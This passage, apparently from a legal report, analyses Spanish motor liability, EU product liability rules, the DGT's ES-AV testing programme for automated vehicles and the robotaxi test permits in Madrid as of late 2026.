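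The other concept is the *hecho de la circulación*, roughly a traffic event. It covers any use of a vehicle as a means of transport, whatever the vehicle's characteristics and whether it is moving or parked. This includes an empty robotaxi driving to its next passenger. Parliament also rewrote Article 1 to match, so drivers are now liable for the risk created by traffic events rather than by "driving". The driver is still the person liable, even though the risk no longer has to come from a person's driving.

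Deliberately using a vehicle to cause harm does not legally count as a traffic event. So if a hacker took control of a robotaxi and steered it into a crowd, the Consorcio would compensate the victims instead of the insurer, up to the same limits. It could then try to recover the money from the hacker.

### A pedestrian with €200,000 of injuries

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody on board hits a pedestrian in Madrid, and the statutory scale values her injuries at €200,000. She can claim directly from the car's insurer. Her claim must describe the accident and identify the vehicle, but it must identify the driver only if she knows who it was, so she can meet the formal requirements even though the car had no driver.

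The insurer has three months to make a reasoned offer or explain why it won't. If it makes no offer in that time without a good reason, it owes interest, which under the Insurance Contract Act rises to at least 20% a year after two years. At that rate, interest on €200,000 is at least €40,000 a year. If the claimant rejects the offer or receives none, she can sue. She normally has one year to act, but her claim to the insurer interrupts that period, and a new year starts when the insurer replies.

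Her own conduct can reduce the sum. If she stepped into the road while looking at her phone and a court put her share of the blame at 25%, she would receive €150,000. The reduction can't exceed 75%, so she would receive at least €50,000 unless the accident was entirely her fault. A child under fourteen would normally receive the full €200,000 even after running into the road.

The insurer cannot use the robotaxi company's failings against her. Article 6 voids any exclusion from cover that the Act does not provide for, so a clause excluding accidents in automated mode would not defeat her claim. The article expressly rules out defences based on the driver's lack of a licence or the owner's failure to meet technical safety duties, so the insurer would still have to pay if the company had skipped a compulsory software update.

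A passenger injured inside the robotaxi could claim in the same way. The driver of a level 3 car would be worse off, because compulsory insurance does not cover injuries to the driver of the vehicle that caused the accident. If the system steered the car into a barrier, the driver would need accident cover or a claim against the manufacturer.

### The insurer's argument from the missing driver

The insurer has one defence left. Under Article 7, it need not pay if it proves that the accident gives rise to no civil liability under Article 1, which is the only liability the compulsory policy covers. Article 1 makes the driver liable, and the owner's liability also depends on a driver, since it is for damage "caused by the driver". If a robotaxi has no driver, the insurer could argue that there is no liability to cover.

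If this argument succeeded, the pedestrian could not simply turn to the Consorcio. Article 7 also applies to the Consorcio, so it could raise the same defence, and in any case the car was insured.

She can reply that Parliament based liability on the risk of traffic and defined traffic without reference to the vehicle's characteristics, so it probably did not mean to exclude a car because of how it is driven. She can also point out that EU law requires states to ensure that insurance covers liability for the use of vehicles, and that the Court of Justice has read "use" broadly. In *Vnuk* (2014), the court held that it included a tractor reversing in a farmyard. That case gives her only limited support, because it concerned which uses of a vehicle insurance must cover, and the directive lets each state decide who is liable.

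Her best reply is probably that the robotaxi company should count as the driver for compensation purposes. A company is an implausible driver under the Traffic Act, but under Article 1 of the Motor Liability Act the driver must pay, which a company can do. Courts may not extend penalties by analogy, but Article 4 of the Civil Code lets them apply a civil rule to a similar case that the legislature did not foresee, if the same reasoning holds. The insurer would answer that liability without fault is an exception and that exceptional rules cannot be extended by analogy.

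A court would probably side with the pedestrian, because otherwise she would have less protection from a driverless vehicle than from a careless motorist. But until a higher court has ruled, an insurer might argue that genuine legal doubt justified not making an offer, and so avoid the penalty interest as well.

If she lost, she could still sue the robotaxi company for negligence under Article 1902 of the Civil Code, for example if it had ignored reports that its cars failed to detect people at dusk. She could also sue the manufacturer for a defective product. Either way, she would have to prove much more than against an ordinary driver's insurer, and the compulsory policy might not cover the award.

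### Recovering the money from the manufacturer

Once the insurer has paid the €200,000, Article 10 lets it recover the money from a third party responsible for the damage. If the braking software was faulty, that party could be the carmaker or the software developer. The insurer has one year from payment to claim, which is short for a dispute about how an automated driving system classified a pedestrian.

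The insurer has less chance of recovering its payout from its own customer. It can claim from the owner if the owner acted intentionally, but careless maintenance is not enough on its own. The Act also allows recovery when somebody without a licence was driving, if the contract provides for it. An insurer might try to apply this rule to an automated driving system, but the rule refers to a person who lacks a licence.

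The recovery action may also fail if one company develops the software, builds the cars and runs the service, because that company is the insured party and there may be no third party to sue. The insurer would then bear the loss and raise the company's premium.

Even if there is a separate manufacturer, the insurer may not find it worthwhile to sue. Suppose the insurer has an even chance of recovering €200,000, and expert evidence costs €80,000. On average it would recover €100,000, which leaves €20,000 after the expert evidence and before lawyers' fees. Suing becomes more worthwhile if the same fault has caused ten crashes and one expert report covers them all.

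The insurer would rely on Articles 128 to 146 of Spain's consumer protection statute, which implement the EU's 1985 product liability directive. Here too, the claimant does not have to prove fault, but must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Software updates are a particular problem because a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. It could clearly argue this about a car that was safe when sold in 2025 but became dangerous after an update in 2026.

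### What the new Product Liability Directive adds

In 2024 the EU replaced the 1985 directive with *Directiva (UE) 2024/2853*. Its definition of a product expressly includes software, whether the developer installs it in the car or supplies it over a network. The developer of an ADS therefore counts as a manufacturer. If its software makes the car defective, the developer and the carmaker can each be liable for the whole loss. The definition also covers some digital services that a product needs to work, which might include a live map that the robotaxi could not drive without.

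Manufacturers cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if an update under their control caused it. They can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update. In the example of the car that became dangerous in 2026, the manufacturer could no longer rely on the date of sale if the new rules applied to the car.

Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can also ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible form. For example, a pedestrian who cannot interpret raw sensor logs could ask for an explanation of the ten seconds before impact.

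Claimants must still prove their case, but the court has to presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal conditions or foreseeable use

The second of these presumptions could be powerful against a robotaxi's manufacturer, because the EU's approval rules set measurable duties. If the recordings show that the car was doing 40 km/h and a pedestrian was crossing in clear view, she has good grounds for the presumption, because the ADS had to avoid hitting her. If she came out from behind a van, the specific rule only required the car to slow down sufficiently before impact, so a car that did this would not have breached that rule. In both cases the manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

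A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proving the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. This suits cases involving machine-learning systems, because even their developers often can't explain a particular decision.

Compensation now also covers psychological injuries, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Nueva Directiva sobre responsabilidad por productos defectuosos*. Spain will have to abolish its current cap of about €63 million on a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect. That could matter for a fleet in which every car runs the same faulty code. But the directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the shopkeeper with the broken window still needs to prove fault.

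The insurer should benefit as well as the pedestrian, because the directive allows claims by those who take over an injured person's rights by law or contract. The insurer would then spend less on proving its claim to recover what it paid.

### Spain and the deadline of 9 December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive. As of 5 December, Spain does not appear to have done so. The law firm Garrigues listed the directive among the consumer directives that Spain had to transpose during 2026. *Liability for defective products* (2025), an article in the law review InDret, includes a proposal for transposing it into Spanish law.

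If Spain misses the deadline, the pedestrian cannot rely directly on the directive against a private manufacturer, because directives bind only states. Spanish judges would have to interpret the existing consumer statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. They could perhaps treat software as a product, but it would be harder to read a detailed set of presumptions into a statute that places the burden of proof on the claimant. She might be able to claim against the Spanish state for losses caused by late transposition, but that would require a second lawsuit.

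Even if Spain transposed the new directive on time, some cars would remain under the old rules. The 1985 directive continues to apply to products placed on the market before 9 December 2026 (Carrasco Perera, 2024), which would normally include the robotaxis already in Spain for tests. However, under the new directive's recitals, a substantial modification by software counts as a new placing on the market. A claimant could therefore argue that a large update in 2027 brought an older car under the new rules, though a routine correction would not.

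Carrasco Perera describes the directive as maximum harmonisation, meaning that states may not give consumers more or less protection unless the directive allows it, so Spain has little freedom over the content. Manufacturers can generally argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. However, the directive lets states exclude this defence for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it, so Parliament could consider excluding it for ADS.

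### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

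The loss matters mainly for claims against the company that runs the cars. The Product Liability Directive covers defects, but a robotaxi can cause harm without being defective, for example if the company mistakenly sends it out in heavy rain, outside its operational design domain (ODD). A pedestrian who had to sue for negligence would depend on the general rules of Spanish civil procedure. Those rules let judges order a party to produce documents and consider which side can more easily obtain the evidence. They could help her prove her case, but they include no presumption designed for AI.

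### Who may see the car's recordings

A robotaxi records far more about a crash than a human driver can remember. EU approval rules require the automated driving system to log events such as its activation, its requests to a remote operator, the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre and any collision it detects. The car's cameras may also have filmed the pedestrian.

She doesn't need these records to claim for her injuries under Article 1, because she doesn't have to prove fault. The insurer needs them if it wants to show that she caused the accident or to recover the money from the manufacturer. It can normally get them from the robotaxi company, because the Insurance Contract Act requires policyholders to tell their insurer about the circumstances of a loss. If the manufacturer holds the data, the robotaxi company can use the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. The Act gives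 users of a connected product access to the data it generates and lets them have the data sent to a third party, such as an insurer.

The pedestrian is not the car's user, so the Data Act does not help her. Under Law 5/2025, the traffic police must give victims and insurers a free copy of the accident report if they ask, even after the police have sent it to a court. If officers extracted the recordings and included the results in the report, she would see them. She can also ask the company for footage of herself under EU data protection law, although the company may have to obscure other people. She would probably need a court order to get the technical logs.

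Event data recorders store a few seconds of data around an impact, but the general rules on them are of little use to a crash victim. Regulation 2019/2144 requires the data to be anonymous and provides for national authorities to receive them for accident research and analysis. It gives victims no right of access to the data.

*El nuevo Título V de la ley sobre responsabilidad civil y seguro*, a legal dossier by Cabral (2025), covers the title on personal data that Law 5/2025 added to the Motor Liability Act. According to the law's preamble in the BOE, the title clarifies the legal grounds for processing data and creates no new obligations, so it would be difficult to derive from it a duty to show a robotaxi's logs to the person it hit. A short statutory duty to preserve the recordings after a crash and show them to the victim would be more useful, because the company that may be at fault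 currently holds most of the evidence.

### Whether Spain needs a new liable party

The European Commission argued in its 2018 strategy on automated mobility that compulsory insurance is already sufficient, because victims can claim from a solvent insurer without proving fault and leave any dispute with the manufacturer to the insurer. The Commission's 2017 evaluation of the motor insurance directive, which the preamble to Law 5/2025 cites, also found that the directive worked well overall and needed no change in most respects. However, that evaluation is weak evidence about driverless vehicles, because there were hardly any on European roads in 2017.

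*¿Quién será responsable si un robotaxi tiene un accidente?*, an opinion column in El Español (August 2026), predicted that the spread of robotaxis would force a rethink of some traditional rules on liability, insurance and road safety. Zornoza Somolinos's doctoral thesis, *Vehículos automatizados y Derecho* (2020), examined how automated driving affects motor liability and compulsory insurance. In his 2016 article, he had placed responsibility for autonomous agents on the programmer alone.

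Making the programmer the only defendant would leave the pedestrian worse off. She would have to find out who wrote the software, and the developer might be a small company or based outside the EU. The better argument for a new liable party is about who should ultimately bear the cost. If recovery actions are too expensive to bring, owners pay for manufacturers' mistakes through their premiums, and manufacturers have less reason to correct them. The new directive should help by making defects easier to prove.

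It does not address who is liable under Article 1 when there is no driver. Parliament could fix that with one sentence making the owner liable for injuries caused while an ADS is driving and extending the compulsory policy to that liability. Germany already makes a vehicle's keeper liable without fault, whoever or whatever was driving. The owner is a sensible choice for Spain because the owner already has to buy the insurance, and the victim can find the insurer from the number plate. The Government could not safely make this change by decree, because treating the ADS as the driver in the Circulation Regulation would not settle who the driver is under the separate compensation statute. Even if it did, an ADS has no assets from which to pay compensation.

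## Spain's testing programme for automated vehicles

For now, companies can run driverless vehicles on Spanish public roads only as tests. The DGT first regulated such tests in November 2015 with Instruction 15/V-113, which covered levels 3 to 5 and required a designated driver, on board or remote, who could take full control at any time. It revised the annex in 2020, partly to make it easier to understand, according to its *Escrito Directriz SGGMT 7/2020* (2020). The DGT's *Instrucción VEH 2022/07* (2022) replaced the 2015 text, renamed the driver an "operator" and had DGT-designated centres certify the vehicles. Its successor, Instruction VEH 2025/07, set up the ES-AV programme, which the DGT published on 18 June 2025, according to Gómez-Acebo & Pombo. The programme grades tests by the maturity of the technology, sets detailed requirements for remote driving and admits level 2 systems,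 which the earlier instructions excluded. The DGT now has three months, instead of one, to decide on an application.

Vehicle manufacturers, importers and distributors may apply if they have an establishment in Spain. Software developers, fleet operators, system integrators and laboratories can have theirs anywhere in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Every trial must include a manufacturer, developer, fleet operator or integrator that keeps operational control of the vehicle, so an importer, distributor or laboratory can't run one alone.

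### The three phases

The DGT sets these conditions for each phase:

| | Phase 1: controlled | Phase 2: extensive | Phase 3: pre-deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the technology | New, or tested only in simulation or restricted areas | Ready to run continuously over a wider area | Close to the market or to starting a service |
| Vehicles at one time | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | More than 10 |
| Where and when | Predefined roads, restricted hours | Wherever the system's design allows | Wherever the system's design allows |
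| Safety operator on board | Always | Always | Only if the system's design requires one |
| Other occupants | The applicant's staff, technicians and mechanics | Outsiders too | Outsiders too, depending on safety results so far |
| Liability cover | €5 million | €10 million | €10 million |

If the company behind our Madrid robotaxi had tested its software only in simulation, it would start in phase 1, with three cars on streets marked on a digital map. The cars could carry the company's engineers but not the public. In phase 2, the company could invite residents to ride in ten cars, still with an operator on board.

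A company can apply directly for the phase that suits its technology without completing the earlier ones, but the DGT assigns it to an earlier phase if it doesn't qualify. An authorisation lasts up to two years. After that, the company must renew it or apply for the next phase, and both require a final report on the tests so far.

### When the driver's seat may be empty

Only phase 3 allows an empty driver's seat. A system qualifies if it has already been tested extensively, in Spain or another country, or if it has full or partial EU approval. A robotaxi with EU approval could therefore begin in phase 3 without having driven in Spain.

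The system must also be able to complete its journeys without a person on board. Level 2 and level 3 vehicles always need someone in the seat. Even for a level 4 vehicle, the DGT can require an on-board operator as a condition of authorisation.

The instruction is less clear about whether somebody must supervise an empty car from outside. It says that a remote operator "may be required", which suggests that the DGT could also authorise a car without one. A company that wanted to run its cars with no operator would have only that phrase to rely on, and the rules on operators are written on the assumption that somebody can always take full control.

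### Three routes into the programme

The usual route is an independent assessment by a technical body established in the EEA or by a *technology recognition centre*, a testing body designated by the DGT. For phases 1 and 2, the assessor can follow the DGT's certification procedure or the EU's guide to testing automated vehicles. For phase 3, the list of application documents allows only the EU guide, which makes sense because the DGT's procedure mainly tests whether a person can take over. An assessment under the EU guide must include a safety case, with evidence that the vehicle obeys the traffic rules.

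A company can instead ask the DGT to recognise a test authorisation from another EEA state if the tests and vehicles are similar. Recognition is not automatic, and under the DGT's *Guía de documentación para solicitudes de pruebas en Programa ES-AV*, the company should also submit the documents it gave the foreign authority. Whichever route it takes, it must declare that its test vehicles have the same technical configuration as the one assessed or authorised.

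The exceptional route is open only in phases 2 and 3, for projects with a significant impact on the transport system and on Spain's position in the field. The company must supply real safety data from operations in the EEA or elsewhere, and an assessment of the vehicle. In exceptional cases, the DGT accepts the company's own declaration or a non-EEA country's authorisation in place of an independent assessment. That country must be a party to the Geneva or Vienna convention and resemble Spain in its roads, signs, traffic levels and road safety. The United States is a party to the Geneva Convention, but its roads are much deadlier than Spain's, so a company with American data would have to persuade the DGT that the two countries are comparable.

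In principle, then, a company could send an empty car into Spanish traffic based on its own declaration. One argument for this is that millions of kilometres of real driving can reveal more about rare failures than a few days on a test track. But the company itself collects those data and vouches for the vehicle, so the DGT has to check whether the company has left out unfavourable results. The instruction allows the DGT to consult outside experts but doesn't require it to.

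### Certifying the vehicle

Under the DGT's procedure, the recognition centre first reviews the applicant's documents. These include a risk analysis and details of the software version, the cybersecurity measures, how the car recognises road signs and which traffic situations it can't handle. The centre then checks that the vehicle matches the documents and inspects it for physical hazards, such as loose test equipment.

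In the driving tests that follow, the centre drives the car manually and checks that the operator can override the software with the pedals or the steering wheel. Overriding it with the wheel must take no more than 10 newton-metres of torque, roughly what a five-kilogram weight hanging from the rim would exert. Once the operator has intervened, the system has to stay off until the operator restarts it. The centre also tests automatic braking and lane keeping, and simulates failures that it picks from the company's risk analysis.

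A shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals can't pass the override tests, so it must have an emergency control that stops it as soon as possible. The centre may adapt the other tests to the vehicle's design and route.

A company does not need a new certificate for a software update that leaves the vehicle's functions unchanged, but it must document the changes and show that the vehicle is at least as safe as before. If an update let a robotaxi drive in heavy rain for the first time, the DGT would have to review the authorisation.

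The centres are a possible weakness. A centre may begin certifying while its accreditation by ENAC, Spain's national accreditation body, is pending. Its designation then lasts a year. If its accreditation covers only part of a technical regulation, the centre itself declares that this part is enough for the vehicle in question.

### Operators and remote drivers

Operators and remote drivers must have held a licence for the vehicle's category for at least two years. They work for the applicant but may also work for others. The applicant declares that they know the technology and have the right training, but the DGT's guide makes training certificates optional. The DGT therefore relies mainly on this declaration for assurance that a person can supervise an unfamiliar system for hours and still react in time.

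The rules set no maximum number of cars per operator, but operators must be able to take full control at all times, which limits the number in practice.

The DGT treats remote driving as a separate technology with its own risks. It sets no maximum delay for the video link. Instead, the applicant proposes limits for delay and image resolution, and the recognition centre judges whether they suit the route. If the video arrived 0.2 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.8 metres before the remote driver saw a child step off the kerb.

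If a remotely driven vehicle loses its connection, it must stop itself safely, or at least make an emergency stop if it has no automated driving capability. The centre tests this by cutting the connection and by degrading it, including in ways that the remote driver can't notice. Automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping must be ready to take over. In phases 1 and 2, a remotely driven car needs a safety operator on board, so a company can't deliver empty cars by remote control until phase 3.

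### Insurance, badge and beacon

The applicant needs civil liability cover of €5 million in phase 1 or €10 million in phases 2 and 3, as well as compulsory motor insurance. These amounts make sense only if they add to the compulsory policy, which has higher limits. The policy must identify each vehicle by its number plate or chassis number.

Every test vehicle must display the ES-AV badge, a round sticker up to 97 mm across that goes inside the windscreen in the lower left corner. The badge shows the plate and authorisation numbers and has a QR code that links to the DGT's page on the programme. It is too small for a pedestrian in the path of a moving car to read, but the DGT's guide allows companies to put larger copies on the sides.

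Test vehicles must also carry a connected V-16 beacon. If nobody is on board, the company must make sure the beacon comes on after a breakdown, by remote control if necessary. This solves one of the practical problems the traffic code creates for empty cars, at least during tests.

### Reports and suspension

A company must tell the DGT immediately about any collision or serious failure. It then has 24 hours from the event to submit a detailed report, which covers:

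- where and when the incident happened
- what the operator did
- whether the system detected the danger beforehand
- the condition of the occupants and other road users
- the data from the event recorder
- video or sensor data from at least the previous 30 seconds

If our robotaxi hit a cyclist at six on a Friday evening, the company would have to deliver all this by six on Saturday.

Every six months, the company also reports the distance each vehicle has driven, with the system on and in total, by type of road, time of day and weather. The report lists every time the system disconnected or an operator took over, every minimum risk manoeuvre, every traffic offence and every encounter with the police or emergency services. It is due on the last working day of the month after the period ends, so the report for January to June is due at the end of July. For tests shorter than six months, the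 company reports at the halfway point.

The final report adds the number and causes of collisions, the collisions the vehicle avoided and any cybersecurity failures. The report also compares the system's safety with that of similar vehicles driven by people, if the company has the figures.

These reports would help the Government write permanent rules, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies, because each company sets its own threshold for reporting harsh braking and cautious operators take over more often. The DGT may publish extracts with the main figures and the companies' names and areas of operation, but it isn't obliged to.

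The DGT may suspend or revoke an authorisation at any time for reasons of road safety, traffic flow or operational safety. It can do so in particular if:

- a serious incident occurs, such as a collision with damage or injuries
- the mandatory reports point to a serious risk
- the company operates outside the authorised conditions or uses unauthorised vehicles
- the manufacturer recalls the vehicle
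- the company repeatedly fails to report
- the insurance lapses
- the company breaches any other condition of the authorisation

The tests can't resume until the DGT has verified that everything involved in the operation meets the safety requirements. The DGT can also reduce the number of vehicles instead of stopping the tests. These powers partly make up for the lack of a points system for driverless fleets, because the DGT can stop every car that runs the same faulty software.

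### Whether an instruction can relax a driver's duties

The Circulation Regulation, a royal decree, sets a driver's duties of control and permanent attention, so a DGT instruction can't create exceptions to them. Exceptions are hardly needed in phases 1 and 2, because a licensed operator on board can meet these duties, and the instruction treats that person as the driver "for all purposes".

It treats remote operators in the same way, even though under its own definition they "shall not drive". This is in effect a legal fiction that gives a driver's duties to someone who isn't driving. A remote operator probably isn't a driver under the Traffic Act, so whether the DGT can lawfully allow the driver's seat to be empty depends largely on whether it can create this fiction by instruction.

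The DGT can argue that its instruction does not relax any traffic rules. The instruction requires test vehicles to obey the Circulation Regulation at all times, and only identifies who has to comply. It also complements Article 44 of the Vehicle Regulation, a royal decree that already provides for tests on public roads. When the first instruction came out, ESMARTCITY's *Marco normativo de la DGT para hacer pruebas con vehículos autónomos* (2015) reported that traffic rules already allowed this kind of research. A power to authorise tests would be of little use for automated vehicles if the software could never drive. Taking part is voluntary, so a company that applies accepts the conditions.

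Anyone challenging the instruction would first question whether the director-general for traffic had the power to sign it, since Article 5(u) of the Traffic Act gives that power to the Interior Ministry. The instruction also cites the decree on the ministry's structure, which makes the DGT responsible for developing automated vehicle technology but does not obviously allow it to make rules for the public. Under Article 6 of Law 40/2015, instructions serve to direct subordinate bodies, and the 2015 and 2022 instructions were addressed, in their closing text, to all units of the DGT.

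The DGT could not avoid this problem by granting the exception in each company's authorisation. Article 37 of Law 39/2015, on administrative procedure, voids any individual decision that contravenes a regulation, even if a higher authority issued the decision. The challenger could also point out that the 2025 instruction, unlike its predecessors, does not cite the DGT's power to authorise research tests under Article 47 of the Vehicle Regulation. A court might still consider Article 47, since the power exists whether or not the DGT mentions it.

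Vehicles must obey the traffic rules "taking into account the design limitations of vehicles and their systems", a phrase that could cause trouble by itself. It is harmless if it means that a car must keep away from junctions it can't handle. But the DGT has exceeded its powers if the phrase excuses a car that breaks a rule because its software can't follow it.

An instruction can't relax the duties of drivers, as the challenger argues, but the programme can mostly work without relaxing them if a licensed person can really take control. The DGT's position is weakest if it authorises an empty car with no remote operator, because the Geneva Convention requires a driver and the instruction would identify none. A company could limit the legal risk by assigning one remote operator to each car.

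#### Fines during a test

The instruction makes the applicant responsible for compliance with the traffic rules, but it can't make the company liable for a driver's fines or take licence points from a remote operator. Only a statute could do either. However, obeying the traffic rules is a condition of taking part in the programme, so the authorities could try to fine the company for breaching its permit. Suspension of the whole test would be a far greater threat to most companies.

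### What the Sustainable Mobility Law adds

Ley 9/2025, the Sustainable Mobility Law, contains a chapter on automated vehicles. Ashotel's *Nota informativa Ley Movilidad Sostenible* (2025), a briefing from a hotel association in the Canary Islands, describes the law as laying the foundations for their future regulation. This is fair, because the law doesn't open the roads to them. The law provides for a single office for test permits, but the DGT's instruction had already set up a one-stop shop for applicants six months earlier.

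The law's *controlled test space* for innovative mobility projects, often called a sandbox, could matter more than the ES-AV programme. The Ministry of Transport runs it, and any company, wherever it is based, may propose a project. BOE's *Ley de Movilidad Sostenible* (2025) requires applicants to explain which rules are missing or conflict with their project. A committee of mobility experts then has three months to recommend whether to admit it. If the ministry's office admits the project, the committee normally has another three months to settle the *protocol*, the agreement on how the tests will run. It could therefore take more than six months to get a protocol signed, about twice as long as an ES-AV decision.

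In return, the company might gain an exemption from some rules with a statute behind it, which the DGT can't offer. Article 75 lets the supervising authority stop a project that breaches any applicable rule "not excluded or limited by the protocol", which implies that a protocol can set some rules aside. An exception to the driver's duties in the Circulation Regulation would be much safer legally in such a protocol than in an instruction, but it still could not override the Geneva Convention.

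A robotaxi company probably could not use this route by itself. The law deals with automated vehicles in a separate chapter, which suggests that Parliament expected the DGT to handle their tests. The list of proposed supervisors must also include the authority responsible for the rules affected. For an exception to the traffic rules, that authority would presumably be the DGT or the Interior Ministry, so the company would need its cooperation anyway.

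The sandbox also has stricter rules on participants and liability. Passengers must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. If they suffer harm during the tests, the law presumes that taking part caused it, but the company pays only if it was at fault, breached the protocol or failed to disclose the risk. For injured outsiders, the protocol's guarantees are the first source of compensation. If these don't cover the harm and it can't be attributed to the company or anyone else, the law presumes that the company and the supervising authority share the fault. Either can then be made to pay the full amount, which might make an authority hesitate to supervise an empty car.

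### What a test authorisation does not confer

A test authorisation covers only the vehicles, operators and conditions that the DGT has accepted. It is not type approval, so it doesn't entitle the company to sell the vehicle. The company can't transfer the authorisation, even to a buyer that plans to run the same tests. The vehicles must keep to the ordinary limits on speed, weight and number of occupants.

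The authorisation doesn't include a transport licence or protect the company from claims after a crash. Another country may take a Spanish authorisation into account, but the DGT can't oblige it to.

Completing phase 3 does not entitle a company to a permanent permit. The instruction describes this phase as a check before the company obtains an "administrative authorisation to circulate", but Spain has not yet created such an authorisation for driverless vehicles. A company that finishes its tests can only renew its test authorisation or stop.

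The DGT may extend an authorisation repeatedly, for up to two years each time, and phase 3 has no fixed limit on the number of vehicles. A company could therefore, in theory, carry passengers for years in a large fleet that legally remained a test. However, the programme covers only operations before a vehicle enters service, so a company that kept renewing with the same cars on the same streets would find it increasingly difficult to explain what it was still testing.

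## The Madrid robotaxi permits

Two projects have DGT authorisations to test a total of 36 level 4 robotaxis in and around Madrid. Avomo, WeRide and Uber run one, and Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the other. Both authorisations belong to the ES-AV programme, so they cover tests but not a permanent service. By early December 2026, neither project appeared to have carried a paying passenger or sent out a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

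### The entries in the DGT's register

The DGT keeps a public register of authorised tests. *Madrid se prepara para los robotaxis* (Luis A., 2026) reported on 22 October that it contained two level 4 robotaxi authorisations. FVA-02/2026, in the name of Avomo Cars, covers 20 vehicles, and FVA-03/2026 covers 16 Waymo vehicles. Tesla's older permit, FVA-03/2025, covers a much larger area. According to the website EVMagz, it lets Tesla test 19 vehicles anywhere in Spain until November 2027.

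| | Avomo, WeRide and Uber | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | FVA-02/2026 | FVA-03/2026 | FVA-03/2025 |
| Vehicles | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Test area | About 25 km² between Alcobendas and Hortaleza | Madrid, Alcobendas and Getafe at first | All of Spain |
| Level | 4 | 4 | Probably 2 |
| In the driver's seat | A specialist | A specialist, who drives manually at first | Probably a driver at all times |
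| Timetable | Commercial service by the end of 2026 | First riders in 2027 | Tests until November 2027 |

All three fleets are probably in phase 3, the pre-deployment phase, because phase 2 allows at most ten vehicles at a time. Phase 3 can allow an empty driver's seat, but both Madrid projects are starting with an operator on board. Luis A. says a remote operator is compulsory when nobody supervises from inside the vehicle, although the DGT's instruction is less strict.

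### Avomo, WeRide and Uber

According to a newswire summary on Euronext, the Chinese company WeRide provides the driving technology, Uber provides the app, and Avomo, a division of the Spanish group Moove Cars, manages the fleet. The companies announced their authorisation on 10 September 2026, calling it Spain's first national "operating permit" for level 4 passenger vehicles.

The permit is narrower than its name suggests. *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit* (Popa, 2026) reports that it allows mapping, route validation and operational readiness testing, with a specialist in each of the 20 vehicles. The companies also called it the first national approval in the EU for WeRide's GXR van, but it is an approval to test, not a type approval.

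The vans were on the road within days. *Los robotaxis en Madrid, un pulso entre tecnología acelerada y regulación lenta* (Lamor, 2026) reported on 20 September that about twenty of them, each with a driver, were collecting information on signs, road design and the behaviour of other motorists. The companies refer to "high-demand areas" of Greater Madrid, but Lamor describes a zone of about 25 km² between the town of Alcobendas and Hortaleza, a district in north-east Madrid. The whole municipality of Madrid covers about 600 km².

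The companies expect to start commercial operations by the end of 2026 if they finish their preparations and reach the necessary operational and regulatory milestones. Commercial rides could still have a specialist in the driver's seat. The traffic code would cause few problems for such rides, because the car would have a licensed driver. Avomo would still need a transport licence, and if it charged the public every day, it would find it hard to argue that its vehicles were still only on test.

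### Waymo

Waymo announced its arrival on 20 October. On its blog, it said it was "laying the groundwork" for a fully autonomous service in Spain, beginning with the Region of Madrid. It plans three stages. In the first, local specialists drive electric Jaguar I-PACE cars manually while the company adapts its system to the region's traffic, pedestrians and cyclists. In the second, the system drives with a specialist at the wheel ready to intervene. The third, fully autonomous operation, begins once Waymo has finished its validation and obtained the permits it needs.

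In the first stage, a person does all the driving, so the law treats the cars as ordinary ones. Waymo said this stage would begin "in the coming weeks" (Browning, 2026, *Waymo joins Uber and WeRide in Madrid robotaxi race*). On 28 October, *Los coches autónomos en Madrid arrancan con conductor* (Sandra M.G., 2026) reported that the tests were starting with professionals at the wheel. Waymo plans to drive day and night and to add other areas later.

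The ride-hailing company Bolt has also chosen Madrid for a programme that uses Lucid cars and Nvidia software. It plans to start in 2027 by collecting driving data, so it is at an earlier stage than the other two.

### Tesla's nationwide permit

Tesla's permit covers the whole country, while the Madrid projects are limited to a few municipalities, but this doesn't mean Tesla is closer to running driverless cars in Spain. Luis A. counted only two level 4 robotaxi authorisations in the register while Tesla's permit was in force, so Tesla is presumably testing something else, most likely the supervised driving system it is introducing elsewhere in Europe. That is a level 2 system, so it needs a person in the driver's seat.

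A nationwide permit is easier to justify for a system of this kind, because a human driver watches the road everywhere and is responsible for what the car does. A level 4 system has to handle whatever happens on the road by itself, so its developer starts with an area small enough to map and check in detail.

### No paid or empty rides by December

The reports from the autumn all describe supervised tests. Lamor found drivers in the vans in September. According to Luis A., Waymo said in October that it did not yet offer commercial rides in Madrid. In early November, Hombrados still described the Madrid trials as supervised by humans. These reports don't rule out a trip with an empty driver's seat, but the three companies were competing to be first and would probably have announced one.

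Ten days after Uber and its partners announced their year-end target, Lamor reported the DGT's warning that reaching the market will take a long time. The DGT is the more reliable guide to the timetable, because the companies control how quickly they map streets and train specialists but can't approve the royal decree that a permanent driverless service needs. The companies also have a commercial reason to announce early dates, although they have made theirs conditional.

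Frank McCleary, a partner at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, was more optimistic. He told Browning that European regulators were starting to offer credible routes to commercial deployment instead of "endless, isolated pilots". Spain does not yet offer such a route, because its last phase of testing does not lead to a permanent permit.

### A licence to carry paying passengers

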